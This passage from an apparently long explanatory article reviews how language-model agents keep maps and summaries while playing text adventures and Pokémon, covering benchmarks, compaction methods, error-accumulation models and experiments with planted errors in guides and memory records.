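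Errors can also cluster in one area. An error rate of 3% in the Zork I map would mean five wrong edges. If all five were in the maze, the figure of 0.54 would be much too low for routes that avoid the maze, which would all be correct, and much too high for routes through it.

An agent can also reach its destination after following a wrong edge. If it expects the Kitchen and finds itself in the Garden, it can correct the map and plan again, provided that it reads the room's name and the wrong move has not trapped or killed it. The chance of arriving is therefore not the same as the calculated chance that the written directions are right.

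### MANGO and later work on its maps

MANGO was an early attempt to measure mapping on a large scale. Ding and colleagues started from Jericho, a research collection of text games that can generate solutions for most of its games. They ran each solution, recorded the moves with the game's replies, and built a directed graph from the moves. A model read part of this record and then answered two types of questions. For destination questions, it had to work out where the player would end up after a list of moves from a given room. For route questions, it had to work out how to get from one given room to another.

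Some questions involved reverse moves that were not in the text. The annotators tested these moves by playing the games and discarded any that did not lead back. The table shows the average success rates of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the questions that both answered.

| Question | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Destination, all moves in the text | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Destination, some moves not in the text | 0.32 | 0.59 |
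| Route, all moves in the text | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| Route, some moves not in the text | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The destination scores are somewhat generous because a wrong name spelled like the right one gets partial credit. On questions about moves in the text, both models did significantly worse in games with more rooms, longer paths or more confusing names. The maps were also smaller than the full games. For Zork I, the models read only the first 70 steps, which cover 19 of the 84 locations.

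People found the questions laborious too. In a sample, the student authors answered all 30 destination questions correctly and scored 82% on 31 route questions. They spent about 15 minutes on each destination question and 30 on each route question, and all of them took notes, for example by drawing maps.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4 is several generations old. *Constructing coherent spatial memory in LLM agents through graph rectification* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later tested GPT-4.1 on building the map itself, one observation at a time, using a cleaned version of the MANGO games. The maps of 42 games contained conflicts, with 534 in total, or about 13 in each of these maps on average. Most were directional, meaning that one room had two exits with the same label, such as "north", leading to different rooms.

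Counting the conflicts in a map can miss errors. Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe silent errors, which contradict nothing else in the map. If the agent in the small adventure wrongly records that going west from the Garden leads to the Hall, no conflict arises until it makes that move. Other errors cause a conflict only much later, when two long paths place different rooms at the same spot, and by then the faulty edge may be far from where the conflict appears.

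In another test, newer models tried to repair the maps. The table shows how many conflicts remained when they worked without help and with two kinds of help. The first ranked the edges by how much damage they were likely to cause. The second combined this ranking with a history of changes, so the model could look up why an edge was there and undo a repair.

| Model | Plain attempt | With ranking | With ranking and history |
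|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 609 | 396 | 458 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 874 | 827 | 625 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 841 | 572 | 837 |

All three models started with maps that had 534 conflicts, and their plain attempts made the maps less consistent. A simple program that deleted every edge involved in a conflict left only 98 conflicts, but it also removed 56 correct edges. Consistency alone is a poor goal, because an empty map has no conflicts.

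The cleaning also limits how far these numbers apply to real games. It removed 160 of the original 1,673 edges, including passages that did not reverse as they would on a regular grid. In Zork II, for example, the player goes north from a deep ford to a ledge and down from the ledge to the ford. Zhang, Chen and colleagues treat this as a conflict and say that the way back should have been south. But the edges came from the game's replies, and Zork's passages do not have to follow a grid. A program that applies the grid rule to the original game would mark correct entries as errors.

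### Zork in 2026

Playing a game tests whether a model can cope with a difficult map while also solving puzzles. Gerrits tested Claude Opus 4.5 with and without extended thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 with standard and extended thinking, and Gemini 3 with thinking. A script passed the text of Zork I to the model and sent the model's commands back to the game, for at most 500 moves. The models could see the whole conversation.

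Gerrits used two prompts. The basic one named the game and asked for commands. The advanced one drew on the original manual and explained how to move, fight and handle objects. It also told the model to keep a mental map of all the directions and warned that going south might not undo going north.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored about 75 of 350 points, and the average across all models was below 10% of the maximum. Neither the advanced prompt nor extended thinking made a visible difference, but with only five runs per setting, small improvements could easily have gone unnoticed. The score also doesn't count map errors, so a model could have drawn a better map because of the warning and still been stuck on a puzzle.

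In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.5 knew how the rooms connected but did not plan around the limit on what it could carry, which was probably a bigger problem than its map. It had to bring treasures to a trophy case in the Living Room. It dropped the painting and other items so that it could climb the chimney, and reached the case with only its sword and lantern. It then went back down through the trap door to fetch what it had left, and the door crashed shut behind it again. It could have carried the treasures up the chimney in several trips, but did not do so in the moves that followed.

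### Mapping tests of newer models

*Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test, in which models explored simulated buildings with several rooms and had to work out where the objects were, using either text descriptions or images. The models wrote out their current map at every step, so the researchers could follow how it changed. These maps record the positions of objects on a grid rather than the exits of rooms, but the same kinds of memory problem can arise.

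With images, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% on questions about the building when it was given a record of someone else's exploration, and 46.0% when it explored for itself. Gemini 3 Pro scored 60.5% with the record and 57.3% when it explored for itself. The models took at least 14 steps to explore, while a simple scripted explorer took about nine, and the models' maps were no more accurate.

Over time, the models also introduced errors into parts of their maps that they had already recorded correctly. The table of edges doesn't cover this case, because every error in it begins with a new move. A model that rewrites its whole map can damage an old entry while adding a new one. The researchers then moved or turned some of the objects and let the models look again. The models often kept the outdated positions in their maps even after seeing the new ones, especially when they worked from images.

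*When LLM Agent Teams Fail at Topological Spatial Reasoning Under Partial Observability* (Gama, Diguet and Ranasinghe, 2026) describes an experiment that removed errors in the map. Teams of three agents had to find and defuse five bombs in a network of rooms, and the harness gave every agent a correct text version of the whole map on each turn. Each agent also kept a belief template, a structured record of its position, the known bombs, the likely positions of its teammates, its tools and recent messages. The agents could still be wrong about where things were, but not because the harness had given them a false connection between rooms.

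The table shows the results for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025.

| Rooms | Average rounds to finish | Average score (maximum 90) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 90 |
| 8 | 14 | 90 |
| 16 | 20 | 90 |
| 53 | 79 | 83 |
| 100 | 100 (the limit) | 20 |

Gama and colleagues conclude that agents are less able to maintain a consistent picture of the world in large, partially visible environments. The belief templates may well have contained more errors on larger maps, and Gama and colleagues note that such records can accumulate inconsistencies, but they did not count the errors. Larger maps also require longer walks, and the limit stayed at 100 rounds. Without a perfect planner's score on the same maps, it is unclear how much of the drop in performance comes from mistakes and how much from distance. The experiment does show that a correct map in the prompt did not keep performance high.

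### When a map is not enough

Derek James, who builds text adventures to test language models, reached a similar conclusion for a time. *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited* (James, June 2026) describes a dungeon with only ten rooms. The harness let the agent keep a map across turns and check its inventory. It also made the agent write down hypotheses, choose actions to test them, and update them afterwards. The agents, which included Claude Opus 4.8, still struggled with the first main puzzle.

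In the puzzle, a crank turns a round chamber two rooms away. The chamber has openings that must line up with the doorways of the rooms around it. A diagram next to the crank shows in green which sides are open. If the south side is green, the player can enter the chamber from the room to its south by going north. The agents almost always looked instead for a new exit leading south from the room they were in. They also often treated the crank as if it changed the diagram itself or the exits of the crank room.

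This is evidence that a map tool does not make up for weak reasoning about cause and effect. It doesn't show that a correct map would be insufficient, because the agents drew the maps themselves and James gives no figures for their accuracy. Even a map that was right when the agent drew it would fail on this puzzle if its edges were fixed, because turning the crank changes which rooms connect. An edge into the chamber is correct only for some positions of the crank.

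The agent needs an entry that includes the condition, such as "Foyer, north → chamber, when the crank is at position 3". In *Testing Fable 5 on Text Adventure Games*, James (2026) had added a separate diagram of causes and effects to the harness, which could hold such entries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed that a doorway had opened and correctly worked out that the crank controlled the chamber, but did not add this to the diagram. Claude Fable 5 added that position 3 opened the north arch, and gave as evidence that the arch had been closed at positions 1 and 4. This was a single trial, but the entry is a good model for a map because it gives the condition and the observations behind it, and makes no claim about position 2.

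Correct information about nearby rooms can help in simpler situations. Ding and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 284 moments from text games at which the best action was to move somewhere. Both models chose better when the prompt listed where the nearby exits led. Because every moment called for a move, the result provides little evidence about puzzles in which the player has to change the map first.

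In August 2026, James reported in *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 had finally completed the ten-room dungeon, in 76 turns compared with 48 for a perfect solution. He had changed the harness slightly the night before, so the success may not be due to the model alone.

Opus 5 found out how the chamber worked while testing a false idea, that the crank opened a gold lock in another room. It walked over to check the lock, and wrote in its notes that the trip would also let it recheck the north arch. The lock had not changed, but on the way back Opus 5 saw that the arch was open and corrected its diagram.

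## What is lost and added when a history is summarised

Opus 5 corrected its diagram because it walked past the arch again and saw that the arch was open. During a compaction, the model makes no new observations and the game does not change, so any difference between the old account and the new one comes from the rewriting.

### What happens at a compaction

*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) includes the full set of prompts for a coding agent, and a game harness could use the same procedure. When fewer than 10,240 tokens remain in the context window, the coding agent's harness interrupts the task and prompts the model for a detailed summary under nine headings. These include the original request, errors and how the agent dealt with them, important decisions, pending tasks and an optional next step. The prompt also includes an instruction not to repeat the last two turns in detail,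 because the harness will keep them word for word.

The model's input then keeps only the opening instructions, the summary and the latest turns, much as in *RECAP*. The harness instructs the model to treat the retained turns as the source of truth for the latest state.

Let $H_1$ be the history before the first compaction, $H_2$ the history between the first and the second, and so on. If $S$ is the summarising step, then, leaving the retained turns aside,

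$$m_1 = S(H_1), \quad m_2 = S(m_1, H_2), \quad m_3 = S(m_2, H_3)$$

At the third compaction, the model can read the game's original text from $H_3$, but only a summary of a summary of $H_1$. An error made during compaction becomes part of the agent's record unless the harness checks each summary against the history it replaces, as Source-Judged Compaction and Slipstream do.

### Four changes in the small adventure

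Suppose the agent in the small adventure writes a careful first summary in the Garden after step 6. It then explores a forest for a hundred moves without returning to the shed or the Kitchen, and the harness compacts the history again.

| First summary | Second summary | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The Kitchen is north of the Hall. | (nothing) | A fact dropped |
| The rusty key may open the shed, not tried yet. | The rusty key opens the shed. | A qualifier dropped |
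| Next: search the shed for a lantern. | The lantern is in the shed. | A plan fused with a fact |
| The trapdoor is locked. The game said so when I tried it without the key. | The trapdoor is locked. | A claim carried forward without its evidence |

Every change shortens the text, as the summariser is supposed to do. But the second summary lists a lantern in the shed as a fact, when it was only a possibility in the plan and the game's text has never mentioned one. The entry about the trapdoor is still true, but it leaves out that the agent tried the trapdoor without the key, which is the best reason to go back. It also doesn't show that the observation is more than a hundred moves old.

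Anyone comparing the two summaries would notice all four changes. But if a third summary copies the second exactly, comparing those two won't reveal the error, which can then be found only by checking the first summary or the log.

An agent can also lose useful information when it edits its own notes. A viewer of Claude Plays Pokémon recalled that Opus 4.6 once wrote down what a floor switch in Victory Road looked like, and that the note helped it with later switch puzzles. It then deleted the note while tidying its memory. The loss mattered because the model often ignored the switches.

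### A simple model of loss and accumulation

A small model with invented rates illustrates how such changes add up. Suppose each true entry survives a rewrite with probability 0.95, independently of earlier rewrites. The probability that it survives 20 rewrites is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

If an observation has a 0.99 chance of surviving each rewrite, its chance of surviving 20 rewrites is 0.82. If the chance per rewrite is 0.90, it falls to 0.12. How long 20 rewrites take depends on the harness. If the Gemini harness recompressed its oldest summary every 1,000 turns, an observation from turn 40 would go through its twentieth rewrite at turn 19,000. An agent that rewrites its summary after every move would reach 20 rewrites in 20 moves.

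False entries need a second equation, because rewriting can add them as well as remove them. Let $f$ be the current number of false entries, $a$ the average number that each rewrite adds, and $c$ the share of existing ones that it removes. Then

$$f_{\text{next}} = (1 - c)f + a$$

The number of false entries stops changing when removals equal additions, so $cf = a$ and $f = a/c$. In the table, the summary starts with no false entries and each rewrite adds 0.5.

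| Share removed, $c$ | After 5 rewrites | After 10 | After 20 | Long-run level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

An agent that rarely corrects its account can therefore accumulate many false entries even if it seldom adds one. The two equations are connected because careless rewriting removes false entries as well as true ones. If every entry has a 5% chance of disappearing and nothing else removes false ones, then $c = 0.05$ and the long-run level is 10.

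Real rates would vary. A summariser is likely to copy the main goal every time and drop the description of a floor tile in the first rewrite. False entries can also lead to more false entries. For example, a summary that wrongly lists a cellar may later list a lantern for it. If each existing false entry adds another $b$ per rewrite on average, the long-run level rises to $a/(c-b)$, and the number of false entries grows without limit once $b$ reaches $c$. With $a = 0.5$, $c = 0.1$ and $b = 0.05$, the level doubles from 5 to 10.

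### Why agents can play better with a summary

A long history can make an agent plan worse, even when the history is accurate and fits into the context window. Google reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans once the Pokémon agent's context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens.

*State Design Matters* (Wong, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) directly compared histories with summaries in three simple environments. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves three disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In Messenger, the player crosses a grid to collect a message and deliver it while avoiding an enemy. BabyAI is a grid world in which the player follows instructions, such as to open a door or put one object next to another.

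Eight open models received either the history of their moves or a summary of at most 25 tokens, which the same model rewrote after every move. The table shows the average scores in the first two games, where 1 means success. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between history and summary.

| Model | Hanoi, history | Hanoi, summary | Messenger, history | Messenger, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
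| LLaVA-Phi3-3.8B | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.14* |
| LLaVA-7B | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 0.08 | 0.39* | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.03 | 0.25* | 0.20 | 0.35* |
| Phi4-14B | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.46 | 0.70* | 0.53 | 1.00* |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.81 | 0.98* | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

Summaries helped seven of the eight models in Hanoi, where the best move depends only on where the disks are now. The game also shows the disks' positions on every turn, so the agent loses nothing if the summary leaves out the past. In Messenger, summaries helped four models and hurt four. The bad summaries often named the nearby characters but omitted their distances or the results of recent moves.

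The results in BabyAI were also mixed, and none of the differences was statistically significant. With a summary, the smallest model's score on walking to an object rose from 0.28 to 0.52, while LLaVA-7B's fell from 0.72 to 0.44. Qwen3-VL-32B's score on opening doors fell from 0.80 to 0.40. Some summaries included object pickups that had not happened, but Wong and colleagues give no count.

Wong and colleagues had a program write a perfect summary for Hanoi, to separate the benefit of a shorter input from the harm done by summarising errors. DeepSeek-R1-14B scored 0.35 with the history, 0.49 with its own summary and 0.57 with the perfect one. Llama3.1-8B scored 0.15, 0.23 and 0.27. For both models, shortening the input helped more than the errors in their own summaries hurt. LLaVA-Phi3 could not act on even a perfect summary, and its score fell from 0.20 with the history to 0.00.

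These figures are rough. DeepSeek scored 0.70 with its own Hanoi summary in the main comparison but 0.49 in this one. Its perfect average in Messenger is also reported with a standard deviation of 0.17, which is impossible if no run can score above 1.

The setting was also easier than a long Pokémon run. The "long" history in Messenger covered at most ten moves. The summariser's prompt included the recent history as well as the previous summary, so the model could still correct an old mistake.

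### Prose, symbols and maps

A summary can also store the state as fields or symbols rather than sentences, which leaves less room for vague wording. In a separate test, Wong and colleagues changed how the prompt described the current state. Llama3.3-70B scored 0.67 in Hanoi with a prose description, 0.27 with a dictionary that listed the disks on each peg, and 0.22 with a grid of numbers. Some models misread the grid, for example by treating the −1 that marked an empty space as a disk. DeepSeek-R1-14B scored higher with the dictionary than with prose (0.45 against 0.33), but the difference was not significant.

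In Messenger, DeepSeek-R1-14B scored 0.58 with prose and 0.39 with a symbolic grid. Adding the player's own coordinates to the prose raised the model's score to 0.75, but no other model gained significantly from this. Prose was the safest format overall, at least for these models, which are mostly small and all old by the standards of late 2026.

Wong and colleagues gave models either a picture of the game or an instruction to draw a text map before each move. Qwen3-VL-32B's score on picking up objects rose from 0.10 to 1.00 when it drew a map, but only to 0.30 with the picture. Qwen2.5VL-7B's score on the same task rose from 0.24 to 0.68 when it drew its own map, but fell to 0.16 when a program supplied a correct one.

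Wong and colleagues conclude that drawing the map helps because it makes the model work out where things are. They acknowledge that the supplied map may also have used a layout that was hard for the model to read. Drawing the map did not always help, since it lowered Qwen2.5VL-7B's score on walking to an object from 0.96 to 0.60.

### What stronger models lose

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested twelve recent models as summarisers in *CompAct-Bench*, using web research, coding and office work rather than games. They chose 200 tasks that a fixed agent had solved in three out of three attempts. For each task, they cut one successful attempt at 25%, 50% or 75% of its length and had each model compress the history up to that point to about a tenth of its characters. The fixed agent then continued from the saved state of the environment with only the summary and the original task instructions.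 It was allowed as many actions as the successful attempt had taken to finish from that point.

On average, the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks. The best summariser, Claude Opus 5, reached 68.5%, and the worst 46.0%. Some of the loss probably comes from the limit on actions rather than the summaries. In each type of task, the agent ran out of actions in more than 90% of its failures, and it might sometimes have run out in a fresh attempt with the full history too.

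A more direct measure compares the summaries with the histories. GPT-5.6-Sol listed the information the agent needed at each cut, about 28 items per task, and checked every summary for them. It classified 69.1% of the items as preserved, 25.3% as omitted and 5.6% as distorted, which is about seven omitted and one or two distorted items per summary. Chen and colleagues checked some of these classifications by hand but report no rate of agreement.

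These rates are much worse than the 0.95 in the illustrative model, but they measure the result of several passes rather than a single ordinary rewrite. Each model averaged between 5 and 12 passes to shorten its text to the target length. In the early passes after the first, it saw only its latest draft, but in later passes it saw the full history again. The rates also can't simply be multiplied over many compactions, because the next compaction would start from a text that is already short.

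The changes in the small adventure have close parallels in individual tasks:

- **A fact dropped.** The agent was looking for the name of a yacht. The correct name, "Seeker 1", had appeared twice among spam in its search results. Nine of the twelve summaries left it out, and the other three treated it as part of the spam.
- **A qualifier dropped.** The agent was looking for a school with a Latin name and had just found Emmanuel College, whose name is Hebrew. One summary presented it under the heading "Answer Identified", while several others noted the problem with the name.
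- **A plan fused with a fact.** In the same task, the agent had added "gold rush town" to its own searches. The question mentions no gold rush, but all twelve summaries carried the phrase forward as if it did.

Leaving too much open can also hurt the agent's performance. In another task, the agent had rejected an article because it had eight authors instead of the required seven. All twelve summaries recorded the mismatch, but eight left open the possibility that the article was the right one. The agent ran out of actions with five of those eight and succeeded with the other four summaries. A good summary should therefore record what the agent has ruled out as well as what it still doubts.

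A summary stated an open hypothesis as fact in 56.7% of the failed attempts that ended early and 46.0% of those that ran out of actions. Chen and colleagues do not give the rate for successful attempts, so these figures cannot show how often the error caused the failure.

How much a summary matters depends on what the environment stores. The table compares the agent's average success rates when it continued from the same point with a summary and with neither summary nor history.

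| Point of the cut | Search, with summary | Search, without | Coding, with summary | Coding, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 26.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 15.4% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 7.4% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

A coding agent can look at the files it has changed, but a search agent has only its account of what it found. A game-playing agent is in between, since it can check its position and items at any time but not what a guard said in an earlier town.

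Summarising can also recover facts that the agent overlooked. In one search task, the history ran to about 700,000 characters without an answer. While compressing it, GPT-5.6-Sol connected two results that the agent had passed over and named a likely article. It got the volume, year and page numbers wrong, but wrote that the solution still needed confirmation. The agent looked the article up, corrected the details and finished in three actions, compared with 49 from the same point in the original attempt.

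### Training models to summarise

To test how much the choice of summariser matters, Li and colleagues had the same agent, GLM-4.7-Flash, attempt 200 coding tasks with summaries from each of three models. It solved 55.5% of the tasks with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B, 50.5% with its own and 49.0% with summaries by Qwen3-30B-A3B. The 6.5-point gap between the best and worst results comes from only about one summary per task, and a long game would need many more.

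They then trained the agent with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving tasks. Their method, CompactionRL, lets the agent compact its history during training and gives the summary the same reward as the actions. A summary is therefore rewarded if the task succeeds, even if it is inaccurate. The table shows the share of the 200 tasks that GLM-4.7-Flash solved.

| Training | Without compaction | With compaction |
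|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47.3% | 50.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 52.5% | 48.2% |
| With compaction, only actions trained | not reported | 54.5% |
| CompactionRL | not reported | 56.0% |

After ordinary training, the agent did worse with compaction than without it, even though compaction gave it more room to work. Training with compaction reversed this. After the same training, the larger GLM-4.5-Air solved 66.4% of the tasks with summaries and 61.8% with an uncompacted window twice as large. That comparison favors summaries somewhat, because the agent could fill the smaller window up to four times.

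Poor summaries also repeated outdated claims. In one coding task, a summary by the conventionally trained agent reported an earlier database failure as the current test result, although a later test had passed. The agent kept trying to fix a problem that no longer existed.

The reward for finishing a task arrives long after the summary, and many other decisions influence it. *RECAP* adds a more immediate signal, based on the idea that an agent should behave the same with a summary as with the history it replaces. After a compaction, the agent continues from the summary. At each word or piece of a word that it writes, the method compares the probabilities that the model assigns with the summary, $\tilde{h}$, and with the original history, $h$:

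$$D = \sum_j D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{h}, s_j) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid h, s_j)\big)$$

Here $s_j$ is everything from the compaction up to that point, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Training rewards summaries with a low $D$ and also teaches the agent to act on the summary as it would have on the full history.

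With Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, this improved results by 4.6 percentage points on web research and 4.3 on coding, compared with training on task success alone. The method should discourage a summariser from dropping "not tried yet" when those words would change what the agent does next. But it compares summaries against the model's own behavior, not the true state of the game. If Gemini would have searched for the TEA with the full history, a summary that led it to the same search would score well.

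## How a false entry affects later play

A false claim in a summary does no harm until the agent acts on it, and many never matter. An agent that has misrecorded the color of a house it will not visit again plays just as well. A false claim that affects where the agent goes next is more dangerous, because it may keep the agent away from the evidence against it.

### The loop in the small adventure

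Claim 6 of the running example is that the rusty key opens the shed. Suppose that in the actual game the key fits the trapdoor in the Kitchen, not the shed. Claim 4 of the same summary is that the trapdoor is already open.

| Stage | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| The claim sets a goal | It reads that the key opens the shed and writes "Get into the shed" at the top of its goals. |
| The goal selects an action | It tries the key on the shed. The game replies, "Nothing happens." |
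| The agent explains the failure away | It reasons that the key is too rusty to turn and needs oil. |
| Its actions avoid the evidence | It searches the forest for oil for 60 moves and never returns to the Kitchen, where the key would turn. |
| The next summary repeats the claim | "The rusty key opens the shed once it has been oiled. Oil not found yet." |

The new claim is worse than the old one because testing it requires oil, which may not exist in this game, whereas a single move could test the original. Gemini's search for the TEA was similar. The log also now contains 60 moves about oil and the shed, so the next summariser has plenty of material on both and very little on the trapdoor.

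A belief state with probabilities would gradually have corrected itself. Suppose the agent starts out 90% sure that the key opens the shed. Suppose also that a failed attempt has a probability of 0.3 if the key does fit, because of the rust, and 1 if it does not. After one failure, the probability that the key fits is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 1} \approx 0.73$$

The probability that the key opens the shed would fall to 0.45 after a second failure and 0.20 after a third, provided each attempt was a new test and not a repeat of the same command. By then the agent should be trying the key elsewhere. If the summary only says "the key opens the shed", the agent has no probability to lower, so it can only keep the sentence, delete it or add an excuse for the failures.

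The loop can break at any stage. The agent might pass through the Kitchen for some other reason and try the trapdoor. Testing a false claim can also help, as when Opus 5 went to check the gold lock and saw the open arch on its way back. In long Pokémon runs, some loops broke quickly and others lasted for days.

### Context poisoning in the Gemini runs

Google describes the loop on a larger scale in its account of context poisoning, where the agent keeps pursuing goals it cannot achieve. In the Gemini harness, an error in both the goals and the summaries is harder to remove than an error in only one of them. If a summary drops the TEA but the goal list still includes it, the model will probably keep searching for it and mention it again in the next summary.

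One result was a "black-out" strategy, in which the agent deliberately let all its Pokémon faint. The game then returns the player to a Pokémon Center. This is a sensible way out for a player who really is trapped, but it sets back an agent that wrongly believes it is trapped, because it takes the player away from the area where finding the exit would have corrected the belief.

Gemini 2.5 Pro nevertheless finished both runs. Google credits it with pursuing long-term goals coherently through "real and hallucinated setbacks". The agent could change its goals at any time but generally kept them for as long as they were needed. This persistence helped it finish a game with many prerequisites, but also keeps an agent searching for an item that does not exist.

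### The Claude runs

Claude Plays Pokémon went public in early 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model kept its notes in a knowledge base, and a second instance of Claude criticized its play. Hershey, the developer, told Engadget that the model would still make a guess and then spend "some number of hours believing that's true", while earlier models would have continued forever (*Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*). Most other details come from viewers' accounts, which don't include the full notes, so their explanations of why the model got stuck are interpretations.

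According to one viewer, by the end of the first run the knowledge base consisted almost entirely of falsehoods about how far Claude had progressed and how to continue. Claude kept searching the southern wall of Cerulean City for a way out, and the run was eventually abandoned. Engadget reports that a promising run ended because Claude did not realize that it had to talk to Bill, a character who moves the story forward. These accounts may describe the same run, since observers number the runs differently. If so, Claude got stuck both because its notes omitted the need to talk to Bill and because several false entries led it back to the wall.

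In a later run, Claude got stuck around Mt. Moon, a cave between the early towns and Cerulean City. The road on both sides of the mountain is called Route 4. A viewer reported that Claude knew Route 4 led to Cerulean and concluded that it could get there from the near side without crossing the cave. Whenever it wandered into the cave and got closer to the exit, it let its Pokémon faint so that it would return to the near side and could look for the path again. Its plan therefore took it away from the one route that would have shown the claim to be false.

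Engadget presents the deliberate fainting more favorably, as a novel way to escape Mt. Moon. It also reports that after reappearing at a nearby Pokémon Center, Claude wrongly believed it had made it through the cave, so it deleted all its notes on the cave. Those notes may well have contained useful directions.

The viewer who described the Route 4 belief put Claude's chances of escaping at basically zero, but Claude escaped after 69 hours in the area. The second instance, acting as a critic, recognized that the agent was in a loop, and Claude then decided to go through the cave. Viewers believed that the critic's prompt was written specifically to stop loops, so its success does not show that a model usually notices its own loops.

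Another viewer noticed that Claude tended to visit places its notes mentioned often. It once reached a ladder it had rarely seen, then turned back to check whether a ladder it had seen hundreds of times led anywhere. If this was a general habit, it would hinder exploration, which requires favoring less familiar places. It would also strengthen the loop even without a false claim, because each visit produces more notes about the same place.

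Opus 4.5 did much better at Mt. Moon, which took it about 1,000 steps. It did worst in the mansion on Cinnabar Island, where each switch opens some barriers and closes others. It spent 112,000 steps there, almost four times as many as it had needed for the whole game before Silph Co. Viewers reported that it could not connect the switches with the barriers and kept writing its mistakes down. A note such as "the north barrier is open" can become false when it presses another switch. When Opus 4.5 found the key it needed, viewers credited luck more than understanding.

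Notes also helped in the same run. In the Safari Zone, a large park with a step limit, Opus 4.5 searched systematically and finished in about 8,000 steps, but it left behind an item it would later need for pushing boulders. Much later, it realized the mistake and used its notes to return quickly.

Viewers thought that later models escaped from loops faster. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, while Opus 4.5 was still stuck there at 230,000. Opus 4.7 also seemed quick to notice that an approach was failing, though one account called it slightly more stubborn than Opus 4.6. Abandoning a plan early saves time if the plan depends on a false claim, but Opus 4.7 also abandoned a plan that was workable. When it had difficulty in Rock Tunnel, a dark cave, it left to fetch the move that lights caves up. The trip gained it nothing because the harness already highlighted the tiles it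 could walk on.

A stored screenshot helped Opus 4.7 correct at least one false belief. It had mistaken the Pokémon Center in Cerulean City for the shop, but after looking at the screenshot, it concluded that the building labelled "Poké" was probably the Center. A written note such as "shop, blue roof" would have left out that label.

The win in May 2026 cannot show how much of Opus 4.7's success was due to better handling of false entries. Opus 4.7 could see the boulder switches that had defeated its predecessors, and it could send longer sequences of button presses. It was also lucky that none of its Pokémon could learn Dig. Earlier models had used that move to leave a cave when they were confused, which reset the puzzles they had partly solved. However, the harness no longer included the critic, so Opus 4.7 had less help with loops than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had.

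### Experiments with planted errors

An experiment can compare how an agent plays with a false account and with a correct one by changing the account and keeping the task the same. A single run in which an agent holds a false belief and plays badly does not show how it would have played with a correct account.

Fu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Blind Following*, planted errors in the written guides for a set of tasks called MIRAGE. In the navigation tasks, the agent crosses a village of 12 by 12 tiles but sees only the 3 by 3 tiles around it. In the game, it explores a dungeon, collects materials, makes a weapon and fights a boss. In a third group of tasks, it gathers ingredients and cooks. The errors included a wrong number of steps and a recipe that produces no weapon. Every task remained solvable, and the agent's goal stayed the same.

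The table shows how many of 100 tasks each model completed with a correct guide, an incorrect guide and no guide.

| Model | Navigation: correct | Incorrect | None | Game: correct | Incorrect | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85 | 72 | 30 | 70 | 12 | 16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63 | 19 | 32 | 46 | 16 | 10 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 58 | 24 | 10 | 45 | 19 | 1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 38 | 12 | 1 | 44 | 22 | 0 |
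| Qwen-3-235B | 58 | 31 | 32 | 69 | 26 | 8 |

The planted errors lowered every model's score, in most cases by more than half. But in the game, four of the five models still did better with an incorrect guide than with none, probably because the rest of the guide was useful. GPT-4.1-mini did slightly worse, by four tasks. An agent that throws away its whole summary after finding one error may lose more than it gains.

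The agents did not reliably find the error after repeated failures. Fu and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1-mini up to three attempts at each task and had it write down what it learned from each failure. Given an incorrect guide to the game, it still completed only 12 tasks.

In one of the cooking tasks, an agent kept relying on an instruction from its guide after noticing that it did not work. The instruction was to harvest corn at the farm, but the corn there was not ripe. The agent then saw corn in the store and decided not to buy any, because the instruction was to get it from the farm.

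A general warning that the guide might be wrong, without identifying which sentence, had mixed effects. When stored ingredients had gone missing, the warning raised the success rate from 48% to 60%. With a correct guide to the cooking tasks, the rate fell from 65% to 58% because the agent second-guessed accurate instructions. For navigation with the wrong number of tiles, the rate fell from 22% to 16%.

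In MIRAGE, the agent did not write the guide, whereas in a long run it writes its own notes. This difference matters because a model might trust a manual either more or less than its own notes. The models tested were also much weaker than those of late 2026, so the size of the effect may have changed.

Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MemDoctor*, planted errors in an agent's records of a conversation rather than a game. The agent, built on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, stored what a user had said and shown, merged related records, and later used them to answer questions. The researchers picked questions that it answered correctly and then changed a record it needed. For comparison, they reordered the sentences of the same record without changing any facts, since any edit can alter what a model writes later.

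| Change to the record | Cases | Wrong answers after the change | Wrong answers after reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed fact removed | 130 | 28% | 3% |
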